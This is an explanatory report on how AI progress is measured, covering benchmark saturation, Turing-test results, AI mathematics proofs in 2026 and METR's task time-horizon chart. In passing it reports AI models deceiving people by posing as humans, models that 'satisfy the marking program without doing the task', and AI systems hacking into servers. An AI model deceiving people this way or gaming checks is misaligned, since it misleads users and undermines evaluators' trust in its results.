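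In July 2025, Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest section of its FrontierMath set of advanced mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of them (97.6%) in September 2026, 14 months after the launch. A line from 5% to 97.6% would join results from two different sets of problems, but the corrections can account for at most a small part of the rise.

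Akhtar and colleagues point out that a benchmark can keep separating models well beyond the human line, so reaching that line does not mean the benchmark is saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and the best score is near the highest anyone can expect. To compute their index, they divide the gap between the first and fifth models by the gap's standard error, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce, to get *R*. The index is exp(−*R*²), so it is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise.

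MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with over 12,000 questions. Stanford HAI lists the first model at 91.2% and the fifth at 88.6%, a gap of 2.6 points. With the default settings, the standard error is about 4.1 points, so *R* is 0.63 and the index is 0.67. Akhtar and colleagues begin to call saturation high at 0.7, just above this value.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks examined had high or very high saturation. Keeping the questions private didn't seem to reduce saturation, although only eight of the tests were private. Tests written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of a similar age.

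The count of 29 depends heavily on one setting. To stop very large tests from dominating, the formula replaces the number of questions with its square root, so it treats MMLU-Pro as if it had about 110 questions. If it counted all 12,000, the standard error would shrink to about 0.4 points and the index would be almost zero. The right number is probably somewhere between the two, since questions on the same subject aren't independent. The finding that saturation is common seems reliable, but the figure of nearly half is less certain.

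### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Faulty questions are a worse problem in coding benchmarks than in MMLU, since a program marks the answers. SWE-bench Verified was meant to avoid the faulty tasks in SWE-bench by including only tasks that people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the 27.6% of the set that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions.

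That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. A model that repaired every fault correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84%, so the leaderboard's 76.8% was closer to the practical ceiling than it appeared. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. Because of these two faults, the last stretch of the curve on a chart stops measuring skill at repairing software. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI's own models compete on the test, but its conclusion has outside support, since Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

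### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual tests eventually stop distinguishing between new models, so a chart that tracks AI over many years has to combine several tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a statistical method developed by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The method assumes that a single factor, general capability, underlies performance on all the tests, and it estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty on the same scale.

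Suppose an old model took tests A and B, and a new model took tests B and C. Their results on B show how far apart the two models are, which shows how much harder C is than A. With enough such overlaps, the index can compare GPT-4 with a model released three years later, even if the two have few tests in common.

On Epoch's index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 points, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 142, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so Astra's score being 11% higher than GPT-5's doesn't mean it is 11% more capable. The gains from GPT-4 to o1 and from GPT-5 to Astra are both roughly 17 points, but the first took 21 months and the second took 13. Epoch says that progress on the index sped up in 2024.

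The index has no line marking human performance. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* criticises its scores as purely relative, with no real-world anchor except a correlation with estimates of how long a task a model can complete. To address this, the lab entered groups of people into the database as if they were models, so that an AI can be placed relative to, say, a specialist with a PhD. The lab concedes that a single axis is only approximately right, because models differ in their strengths as well as in overall ability, and AI and people differ from each other even more. The index is better than the older chart for judging whether progress is speeding up, but it is harder for outsiders to understand without a human line.

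### What readers saw

The human-baseline chart has spread well beyond the research community. Contextual AI says that leading scientists and publications used the 2021 figure as a quick way to show accelerating progress, and cites an article in *Science* as an example. In 2024 *Nature* ran a graph from Stanford's AI Index under the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". Voronoi, a site for data graphics, redrew the Contextual AI data for a popular audience. Its later graphic, *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, showed eight tests from Stanford's 2025 report under the heading "AI Models are Surpassing Human Performance". These examples show that editors liked the chart, but not how many people saw it or what they understood by it.

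*Nature*'s headline turned results on particular tests into a claim about tasks in general. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay that takes its title from the headline, argues that beating people on a test named after an ability isn't the same as beating them at that ability. One AI system learned to identify malignant skin cancers partly from rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours. Models may also have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, argues more broadly that tests presented as measures of general ability can't measure it.

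Our World in Data labels its benchmark curves with the skills the tests are meant to represent instead of the tests' names. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most logical continuation of a scenario, becomes "Predictive reasoning". Some translation is reasonable because few lay readers would know what HellaSwag was, but a curve called "Predictive reasoning" crossing the human line suggests a much broader ability than the test measures.

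The choice of tests also affects how close to the human level models appear. Stanford HAI's report covers ClockBench, on which people read 90.1% of analogue clocks correctly and the best model read 50.6% correctly in March 2026. When people misread a clock, they were typically off by three minutes, while the models were typically off by one to three hours. The best model's score would be 56% of the human baseline on Stanford's chart, but the chart doesn't include ClockBench. Most of the eleven curves it does include are at or above the baseline.

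A reader could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that AI levels off once it reaches human ability. Many curves flatten just above the human line because models are approaching the highest score the test allows. On Stanford's scale, a model that answered every GPQA question correctly would reach 123%, because the experts scored 81.2%. If people score 95% on a test, no model can get past 105%. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* gives the early example of ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The best system scored 91% in 2021, and the record rose by only 0.1 points in 2022, although AI was still improving in other areas and OpenAI released ChatGPT that year.

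## Why passed milestones lose their force

When an AI system's score passes the human level on a chart, it is news for a short while and then people take it for granted. Some milestones were expected to matter more, because people had named them years ahead as the moment to take machines seriously. AI systems have now passed the Turing test, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and proved several famous conjectures, but the public reaction was mostly weaker than the people who set these milestones had expected.

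People may react weakly to a passed milestone for different reasons. They may decide that the ability was never really intelligence, a habit that AI researchers call the AI effect. They may have heard so many announcements that another one makes little impression (habituation). Or they may see, correctly, that the test was a poor measure of what they cared about. These reactions look alike from the outside, but only a flaw in the test is a good reason to worry less.

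### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a much stricter version, with interviews lasting hours, by 2029.

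Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's three-way game with 126 psychology undergraduates and then with 158 paid online participants. The interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some AI models got only brief instructions to seem human. Others also got a persona, a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention.

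The table shows how often interrogators took the program for the human, across 1,023 games. Pure guessing would give 50%.

| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
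| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four, so Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late. But his threshold was low, since it allowed interrogators to identify the human correctly up to 70% of the time. Online participants did so in 73% of their games against ELIZA, a program from the 1960s.

The way interrogators used their five minutes is another reason to discount the result. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They tended to justify their choices by a witness's writing style, and the most accurate reasons included a witness not knowing something that an AI would know. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person unnoticed, and of its ability to deceive. On that reading, the result is much more relevant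 to the risk of fraud than to general intelligence.

The news was also hard to present as a first. In 2014, organisers at the University of Reading had announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of the judges. Jones and Bergen had already found that people took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time in an easier version of the test, where the interrogator talks to only one witness.

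### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, with six problems that each require a full written proof. In 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagreed about how fast AI would move, publicly gave their odds that an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

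In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a system that solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. The timeline for Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, also lists a gold for the start-up Harmonic and a silver for ByteDance. An outcome that both forecasters had thought unlikely happened on the last date their forecasts covered.

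Much of the discussion that followed was about whether OpenAI should have announced its score so soon after the students' closing ceremony, and about who had marked the answers. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing the systems with one another or with the students, because the companies had chosen their own testing conditions. His objection to the comparison was fair, but it gave little reason to discount the five correct proofs.

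AI models then reportedly earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, but by that time it was no longer the test that mathematicians argued about. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, written after a conference in Philadelphia that same month, gives the Olympiad one sentence in a summary of progress from models that struggled with arithmetic to models that solve open research problems. Harder results had replaced the Olympiad as a milestone without anyone having to decide that its problems didn't need intelligence.

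### The proofs of 2026

The run of proofs began in May, when OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In July a mathematician at Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. OpenAI followed with solutions to ten more open problems, and on 8 September with a solution to Navier–Stokes, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In October OpenAI released 722 papers at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

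Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable account of the argument. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library declared it correct a day later, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Hardly anyone forecast the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in July the forecasting site Metaculus still put the proof in the 2040s, and a week before it came the site put it at 2035. Only 35 days before the proof, Tao had suggested "maybe 2050". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that a group of experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. One of the few correct forecasts was a half-joking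 post in July that dated the proof to 21 November.

The reactions weren't proportional to the size of the results. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety displaced the Navier–Stokes announcement in the news within hours. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, then signed an open letter accusing the industry of undermining the purpose of their subject. After the Riemann proof, Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* opened with "Math died last week. Or was it the week before?" and then told readers that such breakthroughs don't matter for their lives at all.

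Some people refused to believe the result. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) follows a woman who described herself as a physics graduate student and claimed to have found a fatal flaw in the proof on the day of the announcement. Accounts with large followings shared her claim, and she stood by it after the Lean organisations had certified the proof. None of the three explanations covers this case, because she and her supporters denied that the machine had found a proof at all.

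### Deciding that it was never intelligence

Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect in *Machines Who Think*, her history of artificial intelligence. She wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play a good game of draughts, critics said it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet."

Two psychologists then at Stanford, Santoro and Monin, ran experiments on something close to this. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), the idea came to them while AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players and people kept turning the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do. They listed 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI could also do, such as using logic, using language and remembering, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling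 love. In a survey, 200 people broadly agreed with the division, although they rated humans as more capable on all 20, including doing computations.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. The result held up in further experiments, including one in which participants were simply told that AI was improving. The project had 5,111 participants across five studies.

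Santoro and Monin also called their finding the "AI Effect," but it matches only half of what McCorduck and Tesler described. They had expected people to give less weight to attributes that machines share, but people gave logic and language as much weight as before, and gave love and personality more. The published summaries give the direction of the shift but not its size, so it may be small.

The study also provides little evidence about milestones as warnings. Participants rated what makes someone human, not how intelligent or dangerous a machine is. They also read their articles in the months before ChatGPT's release.

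In 2026, Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* made something like this shift. It argued that because AI can now produce results in bulk, mathematicians should earn credit less for producing proofs and more for judging which questions matter. The article openly changes the standard and explains why, without denying that AI can produce the proofs.

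### Getting used to the news

If people habituate to AI announcements, their reactions should shrink as the announcements accumulate, regardless of content. No published study seems to have followed the same people through a series of AI announcements to test this. Santoro and Monin showed each participant AI news only once, and they end their summary by asking whether people will become inured. The 2026 proofs can't substitute for such a study because the results became more impressive over time. Steady or slightly declining interest in increasingly impressive results might be a sign of habituation, but nobody knows how strong the reaction would have been without the earlier news.

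The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson provides good anecdotal evidence. In November he wrote about a new result on quantum versions of interactive proofs, in which a powerful machine tries to convince a weaker one that a claim is true. He thought that as late as 2025 it would have been among the year's top results in his field, and the author's use of AI would have seemed strange and wonderful. Now he had to remind himself that it had happened at all, according to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026), which quotes the post. Other writers expected the same weariness in their readers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* claims that the proof it reports changes everything, then anticipates the reader's objection: "If every event changes everything, then nothing changes at all."

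The closest proper measurement of how passed milestones lose their force comes from research on weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts to measure how often people in each American county remarked on the temperature. People posted more about the weather when it was unusually hot or cold. When the same unusual temperatures came back year after year, the extra posts dwindled, and people seemed to judge what was normal by roughly the past two to eight years. They still minded the extreme temperatures, as the tone of their posts was just as negative as before.

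The comparison with weather carries over to AI fairly well in two respects. People probably do judge a new result against the recent past, which in AI may be a matter of months, and a drop in talk is weak evidence of a drop in concern. The comparison fails in other respects. People feel a heatwave directly, but most learn of a proof only if a journalist reports it. Hot weeks are also much alike, whereas a chatbot that passes for a person and a proof about prime numbers have little in common beyond the label "AI". Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* also points out that the weather study has no evidence on whether the fading remarks changed what anyone believed about climate change, which is the effect that matters for a warning.

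### When the test was a poor stand-in

Many of the mathematicians who played down the 2026 proofs gave reasons. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compared the Riemann proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a fine achievement in helicopters that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Tao said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof and likened the approach to strip-mining.

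One way to tell this kind of criticism from the AI effect is to ask whether the critics held the standard before the AI proof appeared, and here they did. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* cites a 1994 essay by the Fields medallist William Thurston, who wrote that mathematicians succeed by helping people to understand, not by filling a quota of theorems. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new kind of mathematics. It is still unsettled whether this proof contains any new kind of mathematics. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The Fields medallist James Maynard thought that, once understood, it could rank among the pinnacles of the subject.

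The helicopter argument is sound as a point about mathematics, but people watching for powerful machines care what a machine can do, however it does it. A better objection for them is that skill at mathematics may not transfer to other work. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs suit machines unusually well because a computer can check each attempt, which isn't possible for most work.

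Selection is another fair reason for doubt. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before it released the 722 papers, so the papers cover only the problems the model was able to solve. Some results were also less impressive than they seemed. One of the ten that OpenAI announced in the summer set a new minimum on the arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a quantity derived from a grid of numbers. Commenters on Aaronson's blog objected that it reused a method from the 1980s and that stronger results already existed for similar quantities. Aaronson replied that, in that case, it was odd that nobody had managed it in decades of work on a famous problem. The commenters may well have been right that the idea was not very new, and Aaronson may well have been right that the model was capable.

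Mowshowitz notes that until AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, one could reasonably ask whether it was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That kind of selection explains much less about the Riemann hypothesis, because people had been naming it as the warning sign for decades.

### Specialists who grew more alarmed

Several of the people who heard the most announcements came to care more, which suggests that habituation isn't the main reason milestones lose their force. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI that he wanted to use the publicity to steer people into AI safety. Aaronson's August post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, has a weary title, and in it he says he had spent the past weeks teaching mathematics to children instead of keeping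 up. But he also wrote that it was clearly the last year of mathematical research as he had known it. He said he hoped the world would take seriously the news of AI systems hacking into servers, and by November he was openly alarmed.

In the week of the Riemann proof, the odds on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. (P versus NP asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) Mowshowitz thought this was an overreaction. The general public has not obviously calmed down either. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55% in about a year.

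In December 2024, Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He argued that the news was bound to come, so they might as well feel that way now. Mowshowitz says he felt only "a small lurch" at the proof in November 2026, because earlier results in mathematics had already moved him most of the way, not because he was bored or dismissive. Someone who has raised their estimate of the danger step by step should react mildly to each new step, as would someone who has stopped listening. The two differ in how worried they already were, which counts of headlines and posts don't record.

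## How the chart of AI task lengths is made

The chart of AI task lengths plots each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model will probably complete half the time, against the model's release date. People move on from a milestone once an AI system has passed it, but the line on this chart can keep rising for as long as somebody supplies longer tasks. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, published the first version in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

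### From software tasks to a point on the chart

The first version used 170 tasks from three collections, and a program marked every answer. Sixty-six of the tasks take a skilled person between one and 30 seconds, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a METR collection whose tasks take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. A typical nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a typical eight-hour task is to make a program that simulates financial trades run 30 times faster.

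METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while their ordinary average is two and a half.) The paper used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 HCAST tasks with no human times, the researchers estimated the length.

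Each AI model then attempted each of the same tasks about eight times, using a harness, the software that gives a model its tools. The researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a sliding score, they set the pass mark at human performance.

The final step turns thousands of passes and failures into one number per model. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues describe the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 1 down to 0:

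*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task, and *t* is the time the task takes a person. For each model, the fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the curve match the model's record as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The chart shows this value. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

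The vertical axis therefore measures how hard a task is, in units of human working time, not how long a model can work unaided. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. It also says that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who needs longer than a person who already knows the code.

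### Why the 80% horizon is several times shorter

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which comes from the same curve. The odds of success are *p* / (1 − *p*), and rearranging the formula gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

At a 50% success rate the odds are 1, so *t* equals *h*. At 80% the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is four times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.77 and 1.

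For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the whole curve. The ratio of 137 minutes to 25 is about 5.5, so *β* is ln 4 / ln 5.5, or 0.81.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
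| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 27% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%, and GPT-5 still has better than a one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person a full working day. The decline is gradual partly because tasks that take people the same amount of time differ widely in how hard they are for AI. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore largely an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

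The same formula puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but that figure is unreliable. In a list of limitations written for METR nine months after publication, one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. The same author warns that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit its top and bottom separately, and a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon.

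### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The chart's popular appeal comes from the range it covers.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Version of METR's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | First suite |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | January 2026 |
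| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | After the March 2026 correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | | May 2026 |

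Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. By extending the line, they expected the horizon to reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They noted that o3 was already above the trend.

In January 2026 METR replaced the task suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228. It also moved its tests to different software. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the recent part of the line became steeper.

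| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR had not retested the oldest models, so the first row combines old and new estimates. The doubling time depends on the start date chosen, and that choice affects it more than the change of task suite does. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

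On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours.

### Running out of long tasks

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples its task families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the suite contains tasks that favor AI, every model's horizon will be too high, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the line more than any single point on it.

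The intervals have widened as the models have improved. For most of the chart's history they extended about a factor of two in each direction, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". To estimate the 50% point, the method needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few clear failures, the data can't rule out a much longer horizon.

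Adding long tasks takes a lot of work because somebody has to spend days on each one to time it. In January 2026 METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that the organisation had to build much longer tasks. By May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it had put a notice there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

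Cheating adds another uncertainty. Models sometimes satisfy the marking program without doing the task. METR looks for such runs with software and keyword searches, and several people then review the results. Their decisions affect the estimate, because a run judged to be cheating could count as a failure, as a success, or not at all. In June 2026 METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring the cheating, and said the figures weren't robust. For earlier models, the main uncertainty was which tasks happened to be in the suite.

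### The people who set the clock

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticises the human timings because every value on the vertical axis depends on them. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mainly through METR employees' professional networks. Witkin counts around three successful timings per task, often by the same people. He argues that such a small, selected group can't represent software engineers in general. He also objects that METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, which meant they earned more by working slowly.

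The pay scheme also had bonuses for speed and success, so its net effect is hard to guess. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks the scheme encouraged testers to guess quickly or give up early and move on to better-paying tasks. Giving up also affects the timings, because METR leaves out failed attempts. Someone who stops after five hours without an answer has shown that the task takes them more than five hours, but METR counts only the faster successes. METR acknowledges this in its list of limitations and says that testers often failed for irrelevant reasons.

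*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because the tasks cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths and modest timing errors barely change the trend line's slope. The post has had little outside scrutiny, and AI wrote most of its code, but the author published the code and the result agrees with what METR expected.

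Witkin's criticism therefore casts much more doubt on any particular horizon than on the trend. If the testers worked at half the speed of typical engineers, every horizon would be double what it should be. At the original doubling rate, AI would then reach each length about seven months later than the chart implies.

An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more. METR's list credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, with pointing out that most of the longest tasks have no human timings, so a consistent mistake in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If METR's estimates for the long tasks were double the true times, the newest models would lose one of roughly seven doublings since early 2024, and the doubling time would rise from 89 days to a little over 100. ErnestScribbler suggests a similar bias, that METR may have given the harder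 tasks to stronger people, but the public data can't be used to test this.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Kwa and colleagues listed several ways in which their tasks are easier than real work: a program can score them, they involve no other people, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment doesn't change while the AI works. They rated the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are closest to what engineers do.

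In the paper, models do worse on messy tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but have improved on both at a similar rate. This is good evidence that messiness lowered the trend line without making it less steep, at least up to early 2025. However, the evidence covers only the degree of messiness in the suite, and a program had to be able to mark even the messiest tasks. METR has since found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead.

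Witkin also objects that some answers were available online. METR acknowledges that about a third of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families in the chart's subset and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Memorised answers would inflate only some scores. They could also affect the trend if newer models had memorised more of them than older ones.

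The paper includes two checks on this. METR tested the models on a small set of its own unpublished code changes. They did worse than expected from the regular maintainers' timings, but about as well as expected from outside contractors' timings. The contractors had taken 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so the measured human time depends heavily on who does the task. METR also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 for the main suite's 2024 models. The small private set is better evidence because OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found faulty tests and leaked problems.

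Kwa and colleagues wrote that their experiments couldn't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to automate software jobs. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google now show this slower trend.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

A rise from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much room on the chart's logarithmic axis as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the two rises are equally hard for AI to achieve. METR's formula assumes they are, because it makes difficulty a linear function of the logarithm of human time.

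Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption. They used METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, based on the models' successes and failures. They then fitted a flexible curve, the same for all models, relating that difficulty to human time. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes three. A model's horizon can therefore rise from about 2 to 30 minutes with little real improvement, while the next tenfold rise requires much more.

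To check their version, they fitted it on some task families and predicted results on others. It was more accurate than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures, and most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their estimates for those models fall outside METR's published intervals. They don't dispute the exponential growth, because the calculation doesn't use release dates.

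Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into time. After rescaling, this plot was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own improved time horizons were. In effect, METR's straight-line assumption had smoothed over the flat stretch. The published line tracks general ability on this set of tasks, with time labels that are only roughly right in places. The critical forum post *How to game the METR plot* had made a simpler version of this point by showing that accuracy on the HCAST tasks alone predicts the trend.

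METR has conceded part of this. It lists among its limitations that a more flexible curve would be better, but that the suite had too few tasks to fit one for each model and that it wanted a method people could easily understand. Nguyen and Fithian work around the shortage of tasks by using one shared curve for all the models.

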